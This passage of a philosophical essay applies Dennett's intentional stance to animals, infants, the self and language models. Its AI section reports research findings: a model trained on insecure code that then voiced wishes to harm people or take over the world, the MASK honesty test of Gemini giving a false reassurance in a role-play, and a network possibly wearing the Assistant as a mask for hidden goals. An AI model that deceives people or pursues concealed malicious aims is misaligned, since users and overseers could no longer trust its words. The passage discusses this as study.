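
These explanations lead to different predictions. If the call is like a yelp, Tom should make it even when he is alone, but Dennett cited reports of solitary males who saw a leopard and climbed a tree in silence. If Tom only wants Sam off the ground, he should still call when Sam is already staring at the leopard, whereas he has no reason to call then if he wants Sam to know about the leopard.

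The most striking evidence came from a single incident in which a group of vervets was losing a fight over territory and one of them gave the leopard call, although there was no leopard. Both sides ran for the trees, and the losing group regained its ground. One such incident may be luck, and a monkey that did this every week might simply have learned that it works. Dennett proposed that researchers get around this problem by creating unfamiliar situations in which an animal would do something surprising only if it had the beliefs in question. His model was Sherlock Holmes, who stages a false alarm of fire so that his opponent will run to the photograph she has hidden.

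Later experiments tested whether callers consider what their listeners know. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth reported in 1990 that macaque mothers who had seen food or danger called no more often when their offspring had not seen it than when they had. In 2012 Catherine Crockford and colleagues placed model snakes in the path of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. The chimpanzees called more when others nearby seemed unaware of the snake.

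Dennett's classification also makes clear that this research can show who takes the intentional stance and at what age, but not whether the attributed beliefs and goals exist. Tom could have many beliefs about leopards without having any about Sam's beliefs. Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds failed to predict what Maxi would do, but they seemed to believe that the chocolate was in the green cupboard. Conversely, the infants in the 1995 experiment apparently attributed a goal to a circle that an animator had moved across a screen, much as adults do with some machines.

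### Apes that look and apes that point

In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which an actor in an ape costume attacks a man and then, as the man watches, hides in one of two haystacks. The man goes indoors to fetch a stick. While he is away, the costumed actor moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man returns and walks toward the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack at this point, 20 looked first at the one where the man had last seen his attacker. In a second film, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man would have thought the stone was.

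Results at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 10 for the haystacks and one in 60 for the boxes. The actor and the stone were gone by the end, so the apes were not just looking at where the hidden thing was, as the toddlers may have been doing with the mouse. Apes have also given evidence through their actions. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, they responded differently to a person trying to open a box depending on whether that person's belief about its contents was true or false.

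Townrow and Krupenye (2025) studied whether bonobos would inform a person who did not know where food was hidden. A bonobo watched someone hide food under one of three cups while its human partner either watched too or sat behind a screen. The partner then searched for the food and gave it to the bonobo. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner had not seen the food being hidden.

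Tauzin objects that the task was not new to the bonobos. In the training trials, the partner always saw the food and handed it over, so the bonobos could learn that pointing was unnecessary. The test trials in which the partner knew the food's location were almost identical to this training. When the screen blocked the partner's view, a bonobo that did not point got the food only about a third of the time, which gave it a reason to start pointing. In Tauzin's own experiments, both apes and human infants could adjust how they pointed without practice, but only the infants did so to help a partner who was ignorant or mistaken. These experiments, which also tested more participants, weaken the case that bonobos point to inform, although an ape might know that someone is ignorant and have no interest in helping.

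### The behavior-rule objection

Tauzin's explanation of the bonobos is an example of a more general objection. A subject cannot see a belief, so it has to infer one from something visible, such as which way a person was facing when an object moved. But a subject that notices this could instead use a rule to predict what the person will do, without inferring a belief. Perner and Ted Ruffman made this point about Onishi and Baillargeon's infants in 2005. The infants would give the same results if they expected people to look for an object where those people last saw it. So would Krupenye's apes. The bonobos would need only a rule to point when a screen blocks the partner's view. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long raised the same objection to claims about chimpanzees.

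The best reply, which Andrew Whiten proposed in the 1990s, is that the number of separate rules grows quickly as signs and actions are added. Suppose an ape can recognize five signs that someone knows where food is, and this knowledge affects six things the person might do. Linking every sign to every action takes 30 rules. If the ape instead has one internal state that any of the signs can produce and that affects all six predictions, it needs only 11 links. This is Bennett's unity condition applied to the ape's method of prediction. But with only one sign and one action, a single rule is simpler than an internal state. One experiment can therefore seldom refute the objection, and the case for attributing beliefs has to come from many different tasks.

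A few experiments come closer by giving subjects different experiences and then showing them the same film. In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues let some apes discover that they could see through a barrier, and let others discover that an identical-looking one was opaque. The apes then watched a film of a man standing behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked where the man should have thought the object was. A rule about visible signs can't explain this, because both groups saw the same signs. Atsushi Senju and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2011 for 18-month-olds who had worn either an opaque blindfold or one they could see through.

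Critics can still propose a rule that draws on the subject's own experience, such as that nobody reacts to what happens on the far side of that barrier. But a rule that uses what the subject could see from a place to predict what someone else will do there is already close to attributing sight to that person. The greater weakness of both experiments is that they measured where the subjects looked first or longest, and results from such measures have proved hard to replicate in infants.

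## Describing AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals

Programmers explain an AI assistant's mistakes much as the neighbor explained Anna's walk to the wrong bus stop. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks her project uses one software tool when it actually uses another. She adds the correct tool to her instructions and tries again. She doesn't have to decide whether Gemini really thinks anything. But language models differ from people in ways that make attributing beliefs to them less reliable, and it is often unclear what the beliefs would belong to.

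### Three stances toward a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The closest thing to a physical-stance prediction is to do the same arithmetic by hand. In a typical network with 70 billion weights, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A person who did one operation a second would need more than 4,000 years to predict a single token. The prediction would be exact if the person also knew the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens.

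Strictly speaking, even this calculation belongs to the design stance, because it assumes that the chips multiply correctly. A technician who notices an overheating chip may foresee an error that the calculation would not predict. Like updating a Life grid cell by cell, the calculation also gives the right answer for only one case. If the user changes a word of the prompt, the predictor has to redo everything from that word on.

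The more familiar design-stance description refers to training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, developers adjust the weights so that the network continues a dialogue as a helpful assistant would. Someone who knows that a network has been through only the first phase can predict that it may continue a list of exam questions with another question instead of an answer. A design-stance description can also cover the functions of components within the network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a simplified account of how a network completes "Michael Jordan plays". One component carries information about "Michael" forward to the next word,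 and others combine the two names and retrieve the link to basketball. Researchers find such functions by reverse engineering the network.

People sometimes call GPT, OpenAI's series of models, "just a text predictor". *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short forum post, accepts this as a design-stance description but objects to the word "just", which implies that no other description is worth trying. The post also repeats researcher Alex Turner's warning that an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily want reward, even though training selects behavior that earns a high reward. Similarly, evolution favored reproduction, but some men choose to have vasectomies.

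Knowing what developers trained a network to do can be a poor guide to its behavior when training in one area changes what it does in another. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would have written that code. Someone who plants security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the assistant more like a malicious person. They give the same kind of explanation for why a model trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

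These explanations apply the intentional stance to an imagined person and support predictions about quite different behavior, as Bennett required. Surprising results are easy to explain afterward, so a variation on the first experiment provides better evidence. Researchers trained a model on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it. The model did not become malicious in other areas, even though the training replies were essentially the same in both cases. Writing insecure code on request does not suggest bad character.

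The intentional stance also fails in characteristic ways. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the true beliefs it has had the chance to acquire, and Claude's training text contains plenty of information about what AI systems are. Yet a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. We could predict this only by attributing to the assistant some of the beliefs a human shopkeeper would have.

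According to the forum post, it is useful to think of base models (those that have only been pre-trained) as having beliefs, but not as having goals. Saying that such a model wants to reduce its prediction errors adds nothing to the design-stance description. If that is right, base models are an odd case for Dennett, whose method needs both beliefs and desires.

### The network, the conversation or the character

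Anna's beliefs plainly belong to Anna. Beckmann and Butlin review several candidates for what a language model's beliefs might belong to.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the architecture and weights define | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | One conversation may use many machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
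| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | A service may switch models partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other | It may be spread over several models |
| Character | The person-like figure whose words the model produces | It may be only a role |

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot's replies as role play. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A model replies that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. So the model had never settled on an object, although the character it was playing claimed it had. On this account, the network can play many characters and has no single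 set of beliefs of its own. The example is weaker for newer systems that write private notes before they reply, since a model that has noted down "teapot" can answer every question to match.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers looks for a lasting thing that a user talks to, which he calls a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretivists would call this a belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is a real one. He identifies the quasi-agent with the thread. He rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract function, does not change as a conversation proceeds, and behaves too differently from one conversation to another.

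Jonathan Birch thinks only the text lasts through a conversation with an AI system. Data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps. Birch concludes that the companion who seems to be present throughout is an illusion, because a written record contains too little to connect one mental state to the next the way a person's memories and intentions do.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text passes from one step to the next. For every token, the network computes and stores vectors that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on the 100 earlier positions through eight heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 separate links, each carrying 128 numbers. These links are a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread, because a different model that takes over the conversation can't use the stored vectors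 and has to compute its own from the text.

But the vectors depend only on the text and the weights, so a server in Texas with copies of both can recompute what the server in Virginia had stored. Birch's description leaves out how the earlier steps influence the later ones, but he is right that the transcript is the only record specific to that conversation. The disagreement matters if a lasting mind requires a particular kind of causal connection. It matters less for prediction, because a user will expect the same replies whether one machine or ten produce them.

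Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also use prediction to decide which entity has the beliefs. They look for the entity whose behavior one can predict by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things too finely. By this standard, different beliefs might well belong to different entities. A model can use the fact that Paris is in France in every conversation, so it would be redundant to attribute that belief to each conversation separately. But the information that a particular user is allergic to nuts is in only one conversation, so it would be wrong to attribute that belief to the model as a whole.

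Marks and colleagues favor predicting an assistant's behavior from the character that the network produces. They compare the network to an author who has learned to write many characters, and post-training to refining one of them, the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to people in a story. Part of their evidence is that researchers found patterns of activity inside networks that appear when a network processes text in which people are being sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. When the researchers artificially added one of these patterns, the Assistant behaved that way too. The network therefore seems to use the same resources for the Assistant as for the people it has read about.

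This account goes beyond Shanahan's by treating the Assistant as a stable character that training shapes, rather than one of countless passing roles. It leaves open whether anything else in the system has goals. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, the network is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. At the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it whom nobody controls. They are unsure how close either view is to the truth.

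Whether higher-level patterns are real affects whether a character can have a mind. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a subservient bard. Knowing that the queen snaps at the bard whenever he speaks out of turn helps predict the game. But Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind, because an explanation that mentions only the two players is simpler and more robust than one that also gives minds to their characters. They find no such simpler explanation for a conversation with a chatbot, and conclude that if Dennett's account of mental states is right, the chatbot's character plausibly does have beliefs. They locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it doesn't matter how many data centers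 run the model.

If the network is a masked creature, however, it is related to the Assistant as Roberta is to the queen, and the simpler explanation is available. Roberta reveals herself by doing things that make no sense for a queen, such as stopping to look up a rule. A network would similarly reveal a masked creature if its behavior served one goal across many characters, none of whom has that goal. Until someone finds such behavior, it is simpler to attribute beliefs to the Assistant. The Assistant is also a better candidate than Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because attributing beliefs to Wilson predicts nothing that one couldn't predict from its being a ball.

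The choice of which entity to treat as having the beliefs and goals can change an AI system's behavior. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a system to identify with something at a different scale, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can affect how it acts as much as giving it different goals.

### The case for attribution

Goldstein and Lederman's view is close to Dennett's. They regard the beliefs and desires that predict a system's behavior as real mental states, just as tectonic plates are real if the best theory of geology includes them. On this view, the programmer who corrects Gemini's "belief" about her project is using a small part of the best available theory of Gemini's behavior.

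The argument is more convincing for systems that act as well as talk. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss software characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 using the now long-outdated GPT-3.5. The characters live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each has a file that records its backstory, observations and plans in ordinary English. The program passes the most relevant entries to the language model, which writes a plan for the day, and the character acts on it. One character's backstory gave her the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went around the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like, then used their answers in her plans.

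These conversations have little in common apart from the goal of a party, so attributing that goal meets Bennett's unity condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the characters also have beliefs and desires on several other theories. Dispositionalists, for example, identify a belief with tendencies to act in certain ways. Some dispositionalists also include tendencies to have conscious experiences, which the characters may lack, but on one such theory the characters would still be borderline believers. The characters even seem to have what Fodor looked for in the brain, since a file stores sentences that state their beliefs and goals and help to cause what they do. But one can also read the entry about the party as an instruction to the language model to write about someone who wants a party.

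According to Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), a system with free will must act on beliefs and desires, have alternatives to choose from, and have beliefs and desires that make the difference to what it does. List would look for good explanatory reasons to describe the system in these terms, and he does not require its algorithm to be random or its behavior unpredictable. He and Menzies applied the third condition to the monkey's reach. An experimenter could easily check it in Smallville by changing only the date of the party in the character's file and seeing whether the invitations changed. List does not claim that any current system meets all three conditions.

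DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that many of the theories they discuss would give beliefs to much simpler programs. The test that Dennett used to exclude the lectern limits how many systems qualify, and a Smallville character passes it more easily than a thermostat. Anyone who wants evidence beyond behavior can also examine the network. Goldstein and Levinstein do this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they consider internal representations along with dispositions to act.

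### When the prompt changes the belief

Smith and colleagues have these doubts even though they share Dennett's view of belief. They treat beliefs, desires and actions as linked, so that knowing any two helps an observer infer the third. Observers of animals usually know roughly what the animals want, such as food or safety, so they can work out beliefs from actions. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss is no more useful than saying that a squirrel wants to spread its genes. An observer therefore has to infer both beliefs and desires from the actions alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that favoring simple explanations cannot solve this problem.

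The actions are also hard to interpret. In one prompt from MASK, a test of models' honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. MASK counts this as dishonest because the prompt contains facts that contradict the reply. But Gemini also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist might, and Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the situation was real. When they told Gemini after MASK prompts to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. The ordinary assistant here resembles Roberta, and the agent resembles her queen.

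A different prompt gave the opposite result. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did telling it to pretend to be something less plausible. They concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just giving it an instruction to obey.

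When one sentence changes a model's belief about who it is, the change may be a reasonable response to the evidence. The model has its training and the text in front of it, and developers do sometimes build one product on another company's model. Critics can take the change as proof that such beliefs are too flimsy to deserve the name, since no one could persuade Anna in a sentence that she was somebody else. But Anna has a lifetime of evidence about who she is. The secret agent is the harder case for attribution, because the reply expresses no belief about the real world and nothing in it has to reveal that.

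Comparing what people say with what they do can often settle such doubts about them. Someone who says a frozen pond is safe to cross but walks around it shows that they think otherwise. A model that only chats can't be checked this way, because all it does is produce text. If it contradicts itself, there is no more reason to take one statement as its belief than the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that systems that edit files or run programs may provide better evidence, although there are also more explanations of their behavior to rule out.

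Another case from Smith and colleagues shows how an investigator can choose between two motives. A user asked a multiple-choice question, explained that a correct answer would help with a plan to cause serious harm, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer. It might have been trying to mislead the user, or it might have wanted to refuse and chosen a wrong letter as a way of refusing within the required format. The evidence favors the second motive, because Gemma often went on to write that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A system that wanted to deceive would have no reason to say so. Smith and colleagues mention that Gemma may still have wanted to deceive but not been capable enough to hide it. One could test this by checking whether more capable models give wrong answers without saying that they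 did so deliberately.

Some of this uncertainty applies to people too. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. His friends can still predict that he will look for it at home. In the secret agent case, however, the two readings lead to opposite predictions about what the model will say when the role play ends.

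### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

If a model's answers depended only on the role each prompt suggested, its preferences over many unrelated things would probably not form a consistent order. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, asked models to choose between pairs, and looked for utility scores that would predict the choices. The scores predicted more capable models' choices better. Those models' choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, so a low rate is evidence of some order behind the choices.

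Some of this consistency may still come from the method. A model that must choose between two outcomes cannot answer that it doesn't care. If it always picks the first option and the experimenter asks in both orders, it will choose each outcome half the time and appear perfectly indifferent. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' answers to survey questions about values varied a great deal with the format of the questions. Such results weaken the inference from consistency within one format to values that would guide the model elsewhere, though they do not show that the consistency is accidental. The method also records only stated preferences. A network that portrays a single well-drawn character would give consistent answers too, so the finding fits the view that the preferences belong to the Assistant.

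Pursuing a goal takes more than stating a preference. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in 2025 did not fully use their abilities, even on simple tasks, and that prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. This counts against describing these models as single-minded agents, though people often don't fully use their abilities either.

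Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether models fail in the same way each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 10 and a model tries four times:

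| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent. So greater capability does not by itself make failures look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

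This is compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can give consistent answers to short questions and still make incoherent errors in a long task. Such errors don't rule out goals, since a noisily rational agent with a low β also fails in different ways on different occasions while still favoring what it values. Consistent errors don't settle whether a model has a particular goal either. The child who always says that 25 minus 12 is 11 has an incoherence of zero because of a false belief about arithmetic, not a desire to get the answer wrong. The measure does help identify when the intentional stance will predict poorly. If a model's failures on a long task are mostly variance, an observer can't predict the next mistake by attributing a hidden goal to the model.

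### Why people see minds in chatbots

Users seldom make such calculations before deciding that a chatbot understands them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews why people so readily attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and a circle move around described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that the habit helped protect our ancestors from predators. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wasted a little time, but the opposite mistake could be fatal.

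Language strengthens the impression that a machine has a mind. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy on the basis of superficial cues. Until recently, only people could talk sensibly about almost anything, so fluent speech was good evidence of a mind. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for when people see a mind in text that resembles human communication but provides too little evidence of one. They add that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. Ordinary grammar may also contribute, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the software as a speaker.

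The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the comparison with ELIZA fails, because the impression of a speaker soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might only strengthen the illusion. From Dennett's point of view, it matters whether the user has tested a prediction or merely feels understood. A programmer who expects Gemini to stop making a certain mistake, and checks, has evidence for the belief she attributed to it.

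People also attribute more than beliefs to AI systems. According to *The Language Trap*, a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Psychologists distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure, and people can attribute one without the other. If the intentional stance successfully predicts a system's behavior, that supports attributing agency to it, but not experience. For example, a user might correctly predict that a chatbot will apologize for an error, but the prediction would be the same whether or not the chatbot felt any regret.

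## An agent's model of itself and the self as a center of narrative gravity

People also take the intentional stance toward themselves. Anna wants to get to work, so she expects to be at the bus stop at ten past eight tomorrow, and her neighbor expects her to be there for the same reason. She knows more about her plans than the neighbor does, but she can't observe her neurons any better.

### Why a self-description has to be coarse

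Even an agent that could inspect all its own parts could not keep a complete, current record of itself. Suppose a robot has eight bits of memory and uses three of them to describe itself. The whole memory can be in 256 states, but three bits can distinguish only eight, so each description covers 32 states on average. Using more bits would make the description more detailed, but it would stay incomplete as long as the robot stored anything else.

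A complete copy of the robot's state would also have to include the copy itself, and a copy within that copy, without end. The philosopher Josiah Royce made this point about a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England, which would have to show itself. Updating the copy also changes the robot's state, so each update would require another.

These limits apply to an agent's changing state, not to its design. A short computer program can print its own full text by using part of that text as both data and instructions. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher. But a robot that carried its own program would still have to run it to find out what it would do that afternoon. If it simulated every step, including the steps of the simulation, it would never predict its actions before they happened.

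A description in terms of goals, beliefs and plans is useful because it leaves out almost everything. Anna's plan, "I'm catching the 8:10 bus from the bakery", doesn't mention her muscles or the nerves that move them. But she can use it to predict where she will be, when she has to leave, and that she will look for another way to work if the bus doesn't come. Her colleagues use the same terms, so they can plan around it. However, such a description also omits anything that affects her behavior without being one of her reasons.

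### When a prediction changes the choice

An agent that predicts its own choice may make the prediction wrong by believing it. In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who could work out from a man's brain exactly what the man was about to choose. Believing the forecast would change the man's brain, so a forecast that was correct before he heard it might not be correct afterward. The scientist can avoid this problem by sealing the forecast in an envelope, but an agent can't hide its own prediction from itself.

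Whether a forecast given to an agent can come true depends on how the agent responds to it. Suppose a machine has a red lamp and a green lamp, and it reads a forecast of which one it will light, then lights the other. An observer who sees the forecast can always predict which lamp will light, but no forecast given to the machine can come true. In other cases, exactly one forecast can. Suppose a decorator always takes four days plus half the time she has predicted for a job. If she predicts ten days, she takes nine, and if she predicts six, she takes seven. Only a prediction of eight days comes true.

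In many ordinary decisions, a person could predict any of several choices and be right. If Anna concludes that she will have tea, she will order tea, and if she concludes that she will have coffee, she will order coffee. The philosopher David Velleman called this epistemic freedom. Because she would be right either way, she doesn't have to make either prediction on the evidence she has. A waiter who has seen her order tea on 90 of the last 100 mornings should still bet on tea, but when Anna thinks "I'll have tea", she is deciding as well as predicting.

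### Gilbert and the novel-writing machine

An agent's account of itself also has a subject, the "I" that has the goals and makes the plans. Dennett argued in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992) that this self is an abstraction, like a center of gravity, and that people organize their stories about a person around it. He thought that looking for the self in the brain was a category mistake. He imagined a machine whose center of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft. The atom still would not be the center of gravity, just as no brain cell could be the self.

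One objection is that a story needs a teller. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, is fictional, but Melville, who invented him, was real. Dennett answered by imagining a computer that writes novels. He stipulated that it is not conscious and that its designers have not planned any particular novel. The computer prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what appears to be Gilbert's autobiography. Readers can interpret Gilbert as they would any other hero, even though nobody inside the machine is Gilbert.

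Dennett then imagined the computer on wheels, with a television eye. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon describes Gilbert being attacked with a bat. If someone lets the robot out of a locked closet, it sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". The novel has become a fairly accurate account of the robot's life, although the robot still contains no inner author. Dennett thought that human brains produce selves in much the same way, without knowing it.

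The example shows that a first-person autobiography does not require a self to write it. It doesn't show that people lack such a self, because Dennett stipulated that the example contains no thinker. He also argued that selves resemble fictional characters in that some questions about them have no answer. Readers can infer that Sherlock Holmes had two nostrils, since Conan Doyle gave them no reason to think his nose was unusual. But nothing in the stories settles whether Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade. The same question about Aristotle has an answer, even if nobody can discover it.

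If readers had asked John Updike for more about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom, he could have written another novel, but he would have had to invent the answers. Dennett thought people do something similar with their own pasts. Suppose a friend asks Anna whether she took her job for the money or to be near her sister. If neither motive was clearly stronger at the time, her answer may settle how she thinks of the decision from now on without reporting anything that was already true. This is plausible for mixed motives, but much of Anna's autobiography concerns facts such as where she lived and what she signed, and she can be wrong about those.

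Dennett also accepted that one body could have two selves, if its behavior made much better sense as two stories than as one. He mentioned Sybil, a psychiatric patient famous for her many personalities. The journalist Debbie Nathan later argued that much of the case was invented. Dennett already suspected that therapists had encouraged most of the personalities in such cases, but he thought some patients had developed a few before treatment.

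In *Artifactual selves* (2016), Dennett denies that the self is an illusion on this account. He compares it to dollars, poems and software, which depend on material things but aren't made of any material. Sebo argues in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity* (2013) that Dennett made only partial use of his comparison between the self and a center of gravity. Sebo proposes a center of psychological gravity instead, to keep the self simple while making it more useful in explanations. For example, people's psychology would still explain what they do even when their stories about themselves are badly wrong.

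### Explaining a choice one did not make

Dennett took some of his evidence from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In experiments by Michael Gazzaniga, such patients felt an object in a closed bag with the left hand and had to name it. Touch signals from the left hand go to the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere normally controls speech. Some patients holding a pencil pressed its point into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left hemisphere received a clue that the patient could use to start guessing, and the right hemisphere could produce a smile when a guess was close.

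In a better-known experiment, a patient made up a reason for a choice directed by his nonspeaking hemisphere. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the man's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

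Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's mind is a bundle of partly separate systems and that its apparent unity is an illusion. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of patients, and researchers disagree about how divided even those patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two such patients who could indicate, by speaking or with either hand, whether and where an object had appeared on either side of their field of vision.

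Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people with intact brains give questionable explanations of their own behavior. In one of the studies they described in 1977, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their own behavior as an observer would, by picking a plausible cause. On this view, the shoppers took the intentional stance toward themselves, assuming they had chosen for a good reason and looking for it in the stockings.

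Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that individual participants cannot observe an effect that appears only when researchers compare many people. A shopper who examined the pairs from left to right and liked the last one best could truthfully say that she didn't care about position. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task but are more likely to make errors when they explain themselves afterward.

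Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided Smith and Miller's problem in 2005 by changing the outcome of individual choices. They showed 120 volunteers pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked the volunteer to explain the choice. Volunteers noticed about 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent including swaps they only later said they had noticed. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

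Those features cannot have been the reason for the original choice. But volunteers may have had access to their reasons while choosing and then forgotten such a trivial decision. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found support for this interpretation in 2013. People detected 80 percent of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, compared with 33 percent without the interview. A person's quick answer to "why?" may therefore be a guess even when they have access to better evidence.

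### Whether a self needs a story

In "Against Narrativity" (2004), Galen Strawson denied both that all people naturally experience their lives as narratives and that they ought to. He called some people, including himself, "Episodic". Such people know they are the same human beings they were ten years ago, but do not feel that the self they are now was there then. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, agrees with Strawson that many philosophers overrate the power of narratives.

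Dennett could reply that a center of narrative gravity only requires a person's behavior to make sense as a story, which someone else may tell. Anna's neighbor can describe Anna's career even if Anna never thinks about it. Dennett could then still treat the self as an abstraction, but he would have to give up his stronger claim that everyone is constantly composing an autobiography.

Dan Zahavi objects that people have a self before they tell any stories about themselves. Anna can feel a toothache, and feel it as her own, before she tells anyone about it. Zahavi calls this first-person character of experience the minimal self, and he thinks a storyteller must already have it. Gilbert's robot is not a counterexample, since Dennett stipulated that it has no conscious experience. Dennett ended his paper with David Hume's report that when he looked inward he found only perceptions, never a self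 that had them. This report doesn't refute Zahavi, who claims only that experiences belong to someone from the start, not that the minimal self is a further object to be found. But the minimal self has no character or plans, so it can't be used to make the predictions for which Dennett wanted a self.

Velleman accepted much of Dennett's account but denied that the self is fictional. In "The Self as Narrator" (2005), he pointed out that a robot like Gilbert's could act to make its story true as well as record what happens to it. If it writes "I'm going to the library" and then goes there because it wrote this, its narrator controls its behavior. Velleman held that people invent their characters and then really become them.

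This seems the best of the three objections because it explains why people's statements about their own plans are so reliable even though their explanations of past choices often are not. Anna can go to the library because she said she would, but she can't make it true afterward that she chose a pair of stockings for its texture.

### Learned explanations in language models

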